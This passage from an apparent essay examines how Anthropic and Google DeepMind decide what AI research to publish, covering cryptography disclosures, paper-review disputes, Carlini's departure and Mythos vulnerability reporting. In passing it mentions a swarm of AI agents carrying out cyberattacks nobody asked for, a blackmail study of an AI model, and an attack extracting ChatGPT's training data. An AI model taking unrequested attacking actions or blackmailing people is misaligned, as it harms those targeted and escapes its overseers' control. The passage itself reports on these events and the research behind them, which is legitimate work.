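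The abstract and the statement of how the result came about give no reason for publishing. The ordinary scientific reasons probably applied, along with a wish for credit, since an internal model at OpenAI had proved a similar result at about the same time. OpenAI's result also weakened the case for withholding Anthropic's, because by late October 2026 Anthropic's main competitor already knew that AI could solve this problem. When Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, it could still hope to delay others from seeing what such a system could do.

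The paper also discloses roughly how much output the discovery took and that nobody guided the model, which is useful to competitors deciding what to attempt next. It does not explain how to train such a model, so Anthropic kept to its rule about capabilities research. Anthropic is also cautious about publishing demonstrations, but it now seems willing to publish quite dramatic ones.

Demonstrations can also serve safety, because a government is more likely to take warnings about fast progress seriously if it can see an example. A computer-checked answer to a famous question is among the clearest examples, and Anthropic did not need to release the model to the public to provide one. The company has been more careful about access. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months.

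### Two ways of disclosing a weakness

Publishing cryptography research carries more risk, because a mathematical result can also be a method of attack. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, but certain lattice problems seem too hard even for such a machine, so the US standards agency, NIST, has based several of its new "post-quantum" standards on lattices. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one of the four papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

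Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing the papers. Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released its assessment on the same day as the papers. The attack needs a quantum computer and works on "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack matters because it means that the NIST standards' security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than experts had believed if engineers scaled them up in a certain way. At the sizes people use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach.

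The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum systems, choose the highest security level they can support, and make it easy to replace a scheme that fails. It also welcomed such research by AI companies, provided they disclose the results responsibly. Anthropic's handling looks sensible. Responsible disclosure ordinarily means warning the owner of a flawed product and allowing time for a fix. A mathematical problem has no owner, so Anthropic warned people who could judge the danger, and readers got an independent assessment along with the claim.

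On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when.

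The two cases fit a reasonable rule of publishing attacks that nobody can use and holding back those that might endanger systems people rely on. The joint statement also gives three reasons for looking for such weaknesses. The companies want to know what their models can do before releasing them, early discovery gives defenders time to act, and cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The last reason also favours publication, because the public can't gain confidence from attempts it never hears about.

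Outsiders have to take the companies' word that the unpublished weaknesses pose no immediate threat. They do have some indirect evidence of how seriously the companies take the problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI said they were bringing forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The two companies also noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so secrecy may not last long. A government now has a say in what Anthropic publishes, at least in this area, a possibility that *Core views* did not mention.

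### What Amodei's pacing essays say about sharing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that the industry should slow the improvement of AI capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wrote that Anthropic had always put a substantial part of its effort into studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

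That argument makes sharing research more important. If a slowdown is worthwhile because of what researchers will learn during it, the benefit depends on those lessons reaching every company that builds such models, since a discovery kept inside Anthropic would make only Claude safer.

The essay's most concrete proposal for openness is that each frontier company give outside evaluators, from groups such as the nonprofit METR, access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and by late November the company had begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators might see evidence that never appears in a paper. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked out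 an admission that explains why they are needed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the purpose of publishing more clearly than *Core views* did. He wrote that other companies could adopt safety innovations once Anthropic had published them, and that sharing detailed risk analyses would help society oversee the industry. These are two of the three ways he expects the "race to the top" to work. The third is recruitment. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

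Being ahead makes this strategy work better, but Amodei conceded that it also accelerates the field. The advantage of leading is probably small for published research. Google DeepMind could have built Gram on Petri whether Anthropic was first or third, as long as Petri was good. Anthropic needs models strong enough to study, but a rival can find its paper useful even if Anthropic doesn't have the best model.

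Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected more broadly that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate, so in his view spreading its practices is too small a benefit to justify the extra speed. He also suspected that some applicants praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

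### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, doubts that the company can lead its rivals by example. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits Anthropic with publishing valuable alignment research and setting precedents on safety and transparency, but criticizes how the company sees everyone else.

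Anthropic justifies building frontier models partly by saying that it does not trust others to lead. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because judging them more charitably would make its own acceleration harder to defend. The same pressure affects individual employees, who would rather not consider that their work may have done harm. Zarkesh wrote, in a line that EconoTimes quoted, that a company can hardly set an example for rivals it has alienated.

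Amodei's account of the race to the top offers an answer, though he may not have been replying to the letter. He relies on what he calls market-like forces. A competitor that dislikes Anthropic still wants to hire good researchers and keep its customers, so it may copy a practice anyway. Gram supports his argument where tools are concerned. Google DeepMind's engineers could read Petri's code and change what they didn't like, so they had little need to trust the people who wrote it.

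Trust matters more for an agreement to slow down, which was Zarkesh's main worry. A company that slows down loses ground if the others only pretend to. Amodei's evaluators and the laws he proposes would reduce the need for trust, since somebody else would check. Zarkesh replies that ambiguities and judgement calls will remain, and each company will have to believe that the others are trying to keep to the spirit of the deal. Zarkesh is probably right, because even a good inspector can't settle in advance what counts as a new frontier model or a sufficient safety test.

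The letter cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text before later training shapes its behaviour, as an example of building trust. Companies guard these figures closely, and OpenAI released them with no assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but accepts that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it competitively and that the figures are only a rough guide to how harmful a model could be. The example is awkward for Anthropic's publishing rule because loss figures are information about capabilities, which companies that want to slow down together may need to share.

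## Google DeepMind's stricter paper review

Google does not appear to have published its rules for reviewing research papers, whereas Anthropic put its rule on capabilities research in a public document. Most of what outsiders know about Google's review comes from internal messages that reporters have seen and from current and former staff. In 2020 Google's reviewers pressed researchers to soften papers that made the company's technology look harmful. By 2025 Google DeepMind was reportedly also delaying papers because competitors could use them.

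### The Transformer paper

In 2017 researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced a design for AI models called the Transformer. Most earlier language models read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so they were slow to train and often lost information from early in a long passage. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. Its central operation fits on one line:

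$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and stacks them into the tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Multiplying $Q$ by $K^{T}$ scores how well each word's query matches every word's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing too large. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the model uses them to average the values. In a sentence about a tired animal, the model can then take most of the information for the word "it" from the word "animal".

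The researchers also released their code, so a competent team elsewhere could build its own Transformer. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, describes the design as a fundamental component of OpenAI's models, and the T in ChatGPT stands for Transformer. Google also benefited, because it used Transformers in its own products and could read about the improvements others published. But OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot built on Google's idea, and the Transformer paper has become the standard example in arguments about how much Google should publish.

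### Sensitive topics in 2020

In June 2020, according to three employees, Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its existing checks of researchers' papers for problems such as trade secrets. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that December that, under the policy, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. These included face analysis, the categorisation of people by race or political affiliation, self-driving vehicles, China, the oil industry and any study of bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

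The reporters described three papers that changed during review:

- **Recommendation systems.** A senior manager told the authors of a paper on systems like YouTube's to "take great care to strike a positive tone", while adding that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The final version said they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.
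- **Translation.** The authors of a paper on understanding foreign languages softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source.
- **Memorised data.** Researchers showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. They exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and took out a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law.

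Google published all three findings in some form. Its lawyers understandably objected to the legal passage, since a company would rather not speculate in a scientific paper about breaking the law, and the technical result was still published. The edits to the recommendation paper are much harder to defend because they came close to reversing its meaning. Somebody counting Google's papers would not have noticed a problem in any of these cases.

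Four staff researchers told Reuters that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said on the record that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review would amount to censorship. Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, whose departure that month had made the dispute public. Gebru had questioned an order not to publish a paper arguing that language-mimicking AI could disadvantage marginalised groups. She said Google fired her for this, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

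Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of Google's AI research, said the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing work under way to reduce them. A journal's referee might well make the same criticism, but an employee whose company refuses to approve a paper can't submit it elsewhere, as an author can after a journal rejects it. Dean also said that Google had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and acknowledged that too many checks can become cumbersome.

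This is the best-documented episode in Google's paper review, because reporters saw internal pages, correspondence and a draft. Google declined to comment on the story. The evidence concerns Google's own researchers, and DeepMind was then a separate company within Alphabet, Google's parent. It therefore doesn't show that DeepMind had the same rules in 2020, or that the merged laboratory kept Google's 2020 policy unchanged.

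### Publishing less after ChatGPT

In January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT came out, Demis Hassabis suggested in an interview with Time magazine that the industry might soon have to stop publishing its findings openly. He complained that "freeloaders", including some countries, read other people's research without contributing any.

Dean went further the following month, telling staff that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to two unnamed people whose accounts The Washington Post reported that May. He reportedly said that OpenAI had kept pace by reading Google's papers. Less than a year earlier, DeepMind had made its Chinchilla paper public.

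If Google had followed Dean's reported rule literally, it would never have published research that didn't become a product. That would make little sense for safety research, because a company can't sell a finding about how models deceive people. Google's laboratories kept publishing such work, so managers probably applied the rule loosely or only to commercially useful methods.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the change to the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023. But both statements came before the merger, so competition from ChatGPT seems a likelier cause of the new caution and of the merger. The merger probably added to the caution by tying the research to Gemini.

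### The Financial Times report

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Two of the changes, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), were that researchers now needed several approvals and that "strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months.

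The claims rest on quite different numbers of people.

| Claim | Source, as the Financial Times gave it |
| --- | --- |
| Vetting is tougher and involves more bureaucracy | Seven current and former research scientists |
| The laboratory is most reluctant to release papers that help competitors or make Gemini look worse than other models | Three former researchers |
| Authors often have to persuade several colleagues before they can publish | Unnamed people with knowledge of the matter |
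| Managers stopped research showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals | One current employee |
| Managers blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT | The same employee |
| The laboratory does not block papers about security flaws | An unnamed person close to DeepMind |
| The laboratory is updating its publication policies | Google DeepMind, on the record |

The claim that review became stricter is well supported. Seven people agreed on it, the company acknowledged that it was changing its policies, and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left for Anthropic, wrote under his own name that getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult. The two claims about blocked research are much weaker, since each depends on one unnamed employee. Nobody has published the policy, so outsiders can't see how it defines "strategic" or who can grant an exception.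 ITdaily writes that the embargo sometimes delayed papers for up to six months, while most accounts describe a fixed period.

Six months is long enough in this field that somebody else can publish the same idea first. A former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish is a "career killer". A current researcher could not imagine Google releasing the Transformer papers today. That is a reasonable guess, because it is hard to think of a more "strategic" paper.

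Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, made a more sweeping criticism. She said the decision ended an era of openness, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). She doubted that the laboratory would now as readily release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaFold is a poor example, because the reported embargo concerned generative AI that competes with Gemini, and research on protein structure doesn't help competitors build better chatbots. Her broader worry, that researchers everywhere would have less of DeepMind's work to build on, follows more directly from the reported restrictions.

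Meta reportedly also added a further review of FAIR's papers later in 2025. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, based on a January 2026 interview, says that companies in general are keeping private the kind of research they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas between them.

### Google DeepMind's replies

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recalls a brief official statement in which the company said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. The more specific replies came from the person close to DeepMind, who was anonymous, as were the accusers.

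The scientists had complained about which papers the lab publishes. One reply was that it still publishes hundreds a year and is among the largest contributors to the main AI conferences. That is probably true, but it doesn't address the complaint, because a lab could publish 300 papers on robotics, biology and mathematics while holding back the ten from which people would learn the most about Gemini.

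Another was that the changes help researchers, who had become frustrated at spending time on work that the company would later refuse to release. This is a fair point, since a scientist who learns in the first week, rather than after a year, that a project is too sensitive to publish can choose a different one. But early clarity also makes the policy's effects harder to see, because researchers who drop an idea at the start never write a paper. Even a complete list of rejected papers would therefore leave out some of the work the rules prevented.

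The person close to DeepMind also denied that it blocks papers about security vulnerabilities, and said it routinely publishes such work under a responsible disclosure policy. In one public example from November 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, about 90 days after telling OpenAI.

This conflicts with the employee's account that managers blocked the ChatGPT paper because they feared it would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. Responsible disclosure is a reason to delay a paper until the other company has fixed the problem, but it doesn't explain refusing one because of how it would look. An author may have experienced a long delay as a block, or managers may have made an exception to their usual practice in one case. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

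### Whether the rules cover safety papers

None of the reports describes an exemption for safety research or a rule aimed at it. Whether a safety paper meets resistance probably depends on its subject.

The embargo seems least likely to affect work such as interpretability tools or tests for deception, which is about generative AI but gives competitors little commercial advantage. Papers on training methods such as RLHF are more at risk of being embargoed, because a product manager could easily call them strategic. Anthropic says it withholds research to avoid speeding up the whole field, while Google DeepMind reportedly does so to protect its lead, but in both cases other developers don't get the method.

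Google DeepMind's reported reluctance to make Gemini look bad is more worrying for safety. A study comparing how easily users can get round several models' safeguards is safety research, and it makes whichever model does worst look bad. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the newspaper's sources said that the laboratory held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse. If the employee was also right that some of the withheld research showed Gemini to be less safe, the review has stopped at least one safety result of the kind the public most needs.

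A filter like that would distort the published evidence even if it affected few papers. Suppose researchers run ten comparisons, Gemini does better in five and worse in five, and reviewers block three of the unfavorable results. Readers would see five good results and two bad ones and conclude that Gemini is safer than its rivals. They could not correct for this without knowing how many comparisons the lab had run. Anthropic, by contrast, published a blackmail study that was unflattering to its own best model.

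Rules about competitors also matter. Google DeepMind has some of the world's best people at finding flaws in AI systems, and millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. Courtesy towards a rival is a bad reason not to tell those users about a problem once the rival has had time to fix it.

There is also evidence that the review lets a lot of safety work through. In the same week as the Financial Times report, Google DeepMind released a 145-page paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Nolan (2025) reported that it described human-level AI by 2030 as plausible and gave risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm. A company determined to hide alarming subjects would not have released it. But a paper about the dangers of future AI is less awkward for a company than one that measures its current product's faults, so we can infer little from this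 release about how reviewers would treat the second kind of paper.

Google DeepMind's safety team has continued to publish a good deal since then. Paper review may have delayed some of its unpublished work on debate and safeguards, though the team didn't explain in its July 2026 summary why the work is unpublished. There seems to be no later report or company statement on how the review treats safety papers, so the question from the 2025 report is still open. Google could largely answer it by publishing its definition of a strategic paper and the number of safety papers it delays or refuses each year.

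### Staff departures

The Financial Times report linked the stricter rules to some researchers' decisions to leave. Newer figures show that Google DeepMind has had trouble keeping staff, but not how much the review contributed. Nolan's 2026 article takes these figures from an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked about 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left by the third quarter of 2026.

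Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said this decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. Current and former staff told Nolan about other factors over the same period, which were large pay offers from rivals, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Many had also joined to do open-ended research but ended up working on Gemini.

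Where people went suggests that freedom to publish was not the main attraction for most of them. A quarter of those who left in the preceding 12 months went to Anthropic, more than to any other company, and Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research. Researchers who want to publish everything would do better at a university. Safety researchers might still find it easier to publish at Anthropic, but these figures don't separate them from everyone else.

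Departures also limit what Google can protect by delaying papers. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, left Google, which later spent more than $2 billion to hire him back with part of his team from Character.ai. In June 2026 he left again for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A six-month embargo on a paper does not stop a researcher who worked on it from joining a competitor and using what he knows. If strict review makes even a few such people leave, Google could lose more of its advantage than the review protects.

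### Limits on what staff say

Researchers can also tell the public about risks in interviews, posts and talks, where paper review does not apply. In 2026 The Decoder reported that a former DeepMind communications officer had described limits on public talk about the risk of human extinction. That account concerns the company's public messaging, so it is not evidence that reviewers removed the subject from papers. The 145-page paper is evidence that they did not always do so.

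Senior figures have been able to raise the risk of extinction. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement calling for work to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and Fortune covered her views on the subject again in August 2026. These examples do not refute the former officer's account, because an executive has much more freedom to discuss extinction than an employee who needs permission to give an interview.

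Contracts can restrict speech more severely. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that some of the laboratory's British employees had signed agreements never to criticise Google, even after leaving. The dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military work and decided to speak anyway. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. One told the newspaper that the clause was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

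A clause like this matters for paper review because former researchers are among the few people who can describe what the reviewers stopped. If they believe Google could sue them, they will stay silent or speak anonymously, and anonymous accounts are harder for readers to judge. This may partly explain why the Financial Times had so few named sources, though current employees have many other reasons to stay anonymous.

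*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that an executive has since told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a spokesperson said that Google had removed the restriction on former employees from new contracts, and that staff can report safety concerns through internal channels. Employees want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too, because a later executive could withdraw the promise not to enforce it. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, but a researcher who merely thinks that Google was wrong to delay a paper might not qualify.

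## Nicholas Carlini's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic

Most complaints about Google DeepMind's paper review are anonymous, but Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, made his under his own name. On 5 March 2025, four weeks before the Financial Times report, he announced on his website that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic. He said he no longer believed the leadership supported the kind of research he did, and he compared the two companies' attitudes to publishing.

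Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, after a doctorate at Berkeley, and remembered Brain as by far the best place to do research in the open. He joined Google DeepMind when Google merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023.

### Research on attacks

Carlini works on adversarial machine learning, in which researchers attack AI systems to find out how they fail. He describes several of his results on his website. In 2018 he and two colleagues examined a batch of new defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model produce wrong outputs. Most of the defences stopped only the attacks that existed at the time, and stronger attacks got past them. In 2020 he helped show that someone who can only send queries to a neural network can sometimes reconstruct a nearly identical copy of its weights.

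In 2021 Carlini presented a paper showing that the language model GPT-2 would output hundreds of pieces of its training data, including personal information. This appears to be the paper on memorised data that changed during Google's review in 2020. If so, he had been through that kind of review long before the merger.

Research like this is useful mainly when other people can read it, because engineers will keep relying on a broken defence until somebody publishes the attack. Publishing the attack also tends to embarrass whoever built the system, who may be the researcher's own employer.

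### Two beliefs about publishing

Carlini said he believed the science of security and of flaws in machine learning "should be open by default". The field has a lot to learn in a short time, he said, so researchers need to learn from one another. He also believed scientists should write papers for other scientists, without "the puff of a PR release" or the hedging of a legal document. He added that writing what is true is sometimes different from writing what we wish were true.

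He said that Google DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, and that getting a paper approved had therefore become much harder over several years. He had no complaint about his colleagues or the managers he worked with day to day. Although he seemed to outsiders to be publishing normally, he wrote that he had managed it only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". A junior researcher might reasonably have given up, in which case a famous scientist's publications are a poor guide to how the rules affected everyone else.

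Carlini did not say which papers met resistance, who objected or how long approval took. He had given his colleagues a longer document and suggested improvements, but saw no compelling public interest in publishing his internal complaints. Without these details, readers cannot judge whether the reviewers had good reasons. He was also writing about security and privacy research, so his experience is only indirect evidence of how Google DeepMind treats alignment papers.

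Joining a competitor might have made Carlini harsher about Google DeepMind, but he had also considered starting a security nonprofit, for which he had potential funders, and, briefly, taking a university job. The seven scientists who spoke to the Financial Times also described tougher review. The newspaper's report also included an anonymous denial that Google DeepMind blocks papers on security flaws. That denial is compatible with Carlini's account, because a company can make a paper very hard to publish without blocking it.

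### His view of Anthropic

As far as Carlini could tell, people at Anthropic shared his philosophy on publishing security research. They considered it important to train the best models and design products, but did not count this as research and so did not publish it. They treated safety as research and published it because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. In Carlini's words, safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". He noted that some security staff at any company have the separate job of applying what researchers already know to the product.

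This rule is clearer than anything in *Core views*, but Carlini seems to base secrecy on how work is classified rather than on slowing the race. That reason is less convincing, because inventing a better training algorithm is research by any ordinary standard. His rule is also more permissive than what the Anthropic employee said in 2023, that no area of research was automatically safe to publish.

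Carlini formed this view before he had worked at Anthropic. He had spent well over twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers, who consistently said they wanted to make the whole field safer. Those conversations are decent evidence of what the staff believed, but weaker evidence of how the company would handle an awkward paper, because Carlini was a well-known researcher whom Anthropic wanted to hire. He admitted in a note that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

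Carlini also wrote that nobody should ever trust a company completely, and that a company does not want anything. He thought that what matters is what its people want and what its processes make easy or hard. On this view, a publication philosophy can disappear when the people who hold it leave, unless somebody has built it into the approval process.

Carlini chose Anthropic partly for the freedom to publish, but the most important reason he gave was that he could influence the design of powerful models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at supervising others, and a job is easier to leave than a new nonprofit. He planned to stay for a year and then reconsider. He was still there in June 2026, which suggests that Anthropic had kept its assurances well enough, though he might have stayed anyway for access to its strongest models.

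### Testing Mythos

By 2026 Carlini was using models to look for flaws in ordinary software. In *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, he said that earlier models had been too weak to help with security, so researchers could only attack them. Anthropic pays him to find bugs partly to learn what its models can do and to prevent them from causing harm.

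Carlini said in that interview that he tries to "measure what is true" and then "talk very loudly" about it. He compared the situation to Spectre, a weakness in computer processors. Life was more pleasant before anyone knew about Spectre, but the weakness already existed. He was not sure he wanted to make models better at writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack, but he did want to keep track of how good they were at it.

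Carlini discussed Claude Opus 4.6, which customers could already use. It had produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in only about two of 500 attempts. Since February he had also had access to an unreleased model, Mythos. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, a summary of a longer press account, says he tried it on his laptop between events at a wedding in Bali and was staggered by the results. Anthropic's experts warned that the model could hack the systems that most modern computing relies on.

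Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April but gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted them to repair the most important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. Carlini was the first author of the accompanying technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). He and his colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment and got 181 working exploits. They had not trained the model specifically for this, and the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

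Other developers are making the same general improvements, so Anthropic could not have kept this ability from spreading just by withholding its own methods. That makes a prominent warning more useful, though it also shows attackers what they might be able to do. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first if developers released such models carelessly.

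Mythos scored close to 100% on existing tests of hacking ability, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), so those tests could no longer measure it well. The team therefore asked it to find flaws that nobody knew about. A model cannot have memorised such flaws from its training data, so finding them is strong evidence of real ability. The drawback is that each success also gives the team secret information about somebody else's software.

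### Flaws nobody has fixed yet

Carlini's 2025 principle concerned flaws in machine learning, which often have no fix to wait for. The programmer Simon Willison recorded a 2024 remark by Carlini that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years on defending image classifiers and made very little progress. If people had kept attacks on these classifiers secret until somebody found a good defence, most would still be secret, and fewer people would have been looking for a defence. Software owners, however, can usually write a patch, and a short delay in publishing a flaw protects users until then. Carlini could therefore keep quiet about an unpatched browser flaw without giving up his principle.

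His team's April report largely followed this distinction. It gave total numbers, described the testing and discussed a few flaws in detail. The team withheld details of the flaws that owners had not yet fixed, which were more than 99% of the total, and acknowledged that this made some of its claims difficult to verify.

Their partial solution was to publish hashes. A hash function $H$ turns a document $d$ of any length into a short string:

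$$h = H(d)$$

The same document always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can work back from $h$ to $d$ or find a second document that produces $h$. Anthropic published $h$ for some of the flaws and exploits it held, and promised to release the documents later. Anyone can then hash the released document and compare the result with $h$. A match proves that Anthropic had that exact document in April. Before the release, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious, or even real. The hashes also don't show how many false alarms there were, because Anthropic chooses which documents to hash.

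*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) included false alarms among its complaints. The essay accepted that Anthropic was doing largely what security researchers had long urged, but objected that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and could not properly evaluate the decision to restrict the model. Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. Those figures measure agreement about how serious a flaw is, and the contractors saw only reports that had already passed an earlier filter. There is better evidence on false alarms for memory errors, a common type of bug that software can detect automatically. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic had sent it from an older model, Opus 4.6.

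A delay is easier to reconcile with openness by default if it has an end date. Researchers typically give an owner 90 days to fix a flaw before going public, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Google has enforced such a limit strictly, and fell out with Microsoft in 2015 after disclosing a vulnerability under it. In the April report, Anthropic promised to release the documents within 135 days of telling the owner. Under its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, it aims to share details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, or when a patch is out, if that is sooner. The policy allows an exception for a "compelling security-related reason".

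Anthropic's early record of meeting disclosure deadlines was doubtful. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of findings nearly three weeks after it went online, when the policy still set a 90-day limit. Ten findings had passed that limit undisclosed, and another 168 would reach it within a month. Anthropic has since said that it publishes the details of findings that have passed their deadline.

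The larger difficulty is that models find flaws faster than people can repair them. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Carlini had explained in March that repairs take longer because an engineer has to understand the cause and make sure the fix does not break something users depend on. He thought sending a project 500 automatically written fixes would not help, because its developers would spend almost as long checking them as writing their own. He was also reluctant to blame these developers, many of whom had simply tried to give the world something useful.

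A strict disclosure deadline puts useful pressure on a large company that is ignoring a problem, but it may just give attackers a list of targets when the maintainers are a few overworked volunteers. Anthropic says it paces its reports to what maintainers can handle, and its Frontier Red Team has launched a service that open-source projects can choose to join. Pacing is sensible, but the deadline period begins only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so the company can hold an unreported flaw indefinitely without missing a deadline. Outsiders would learn more about Anthropic's openness from the number of flaws it has yet to report than from the deadline.

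Until May, Anthropic required its Glasswing partners to keep their findings inside the programme, Quartz (2026) reported. The partners had originally asked for confidentiality, according to an Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew, and companies have a reason not to publicise flaws in their own products. But other organisations may run the same software, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes concern in Congress that such secrecy could hinder their defence. The new terms allow partners to tell regulators, software maintainers, journalists or the public, provided they disclose responsibly. Disclosure is still optional, so a partner can fix a flaw in its own systems without telling others who might have it.

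## The Google DeepMind AGI safety team's publications

The papers Carlini had trouble publishing were about security. Google DeepMind's main group working on existential risk is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Rohin Shah heads. It publishes a lot of research but now puts more of its effort into Gemini.

### The plan from April 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. The 145-page paper came out in the same week as the Financial Times report on paper review. It focuses on misuse, in which a person deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

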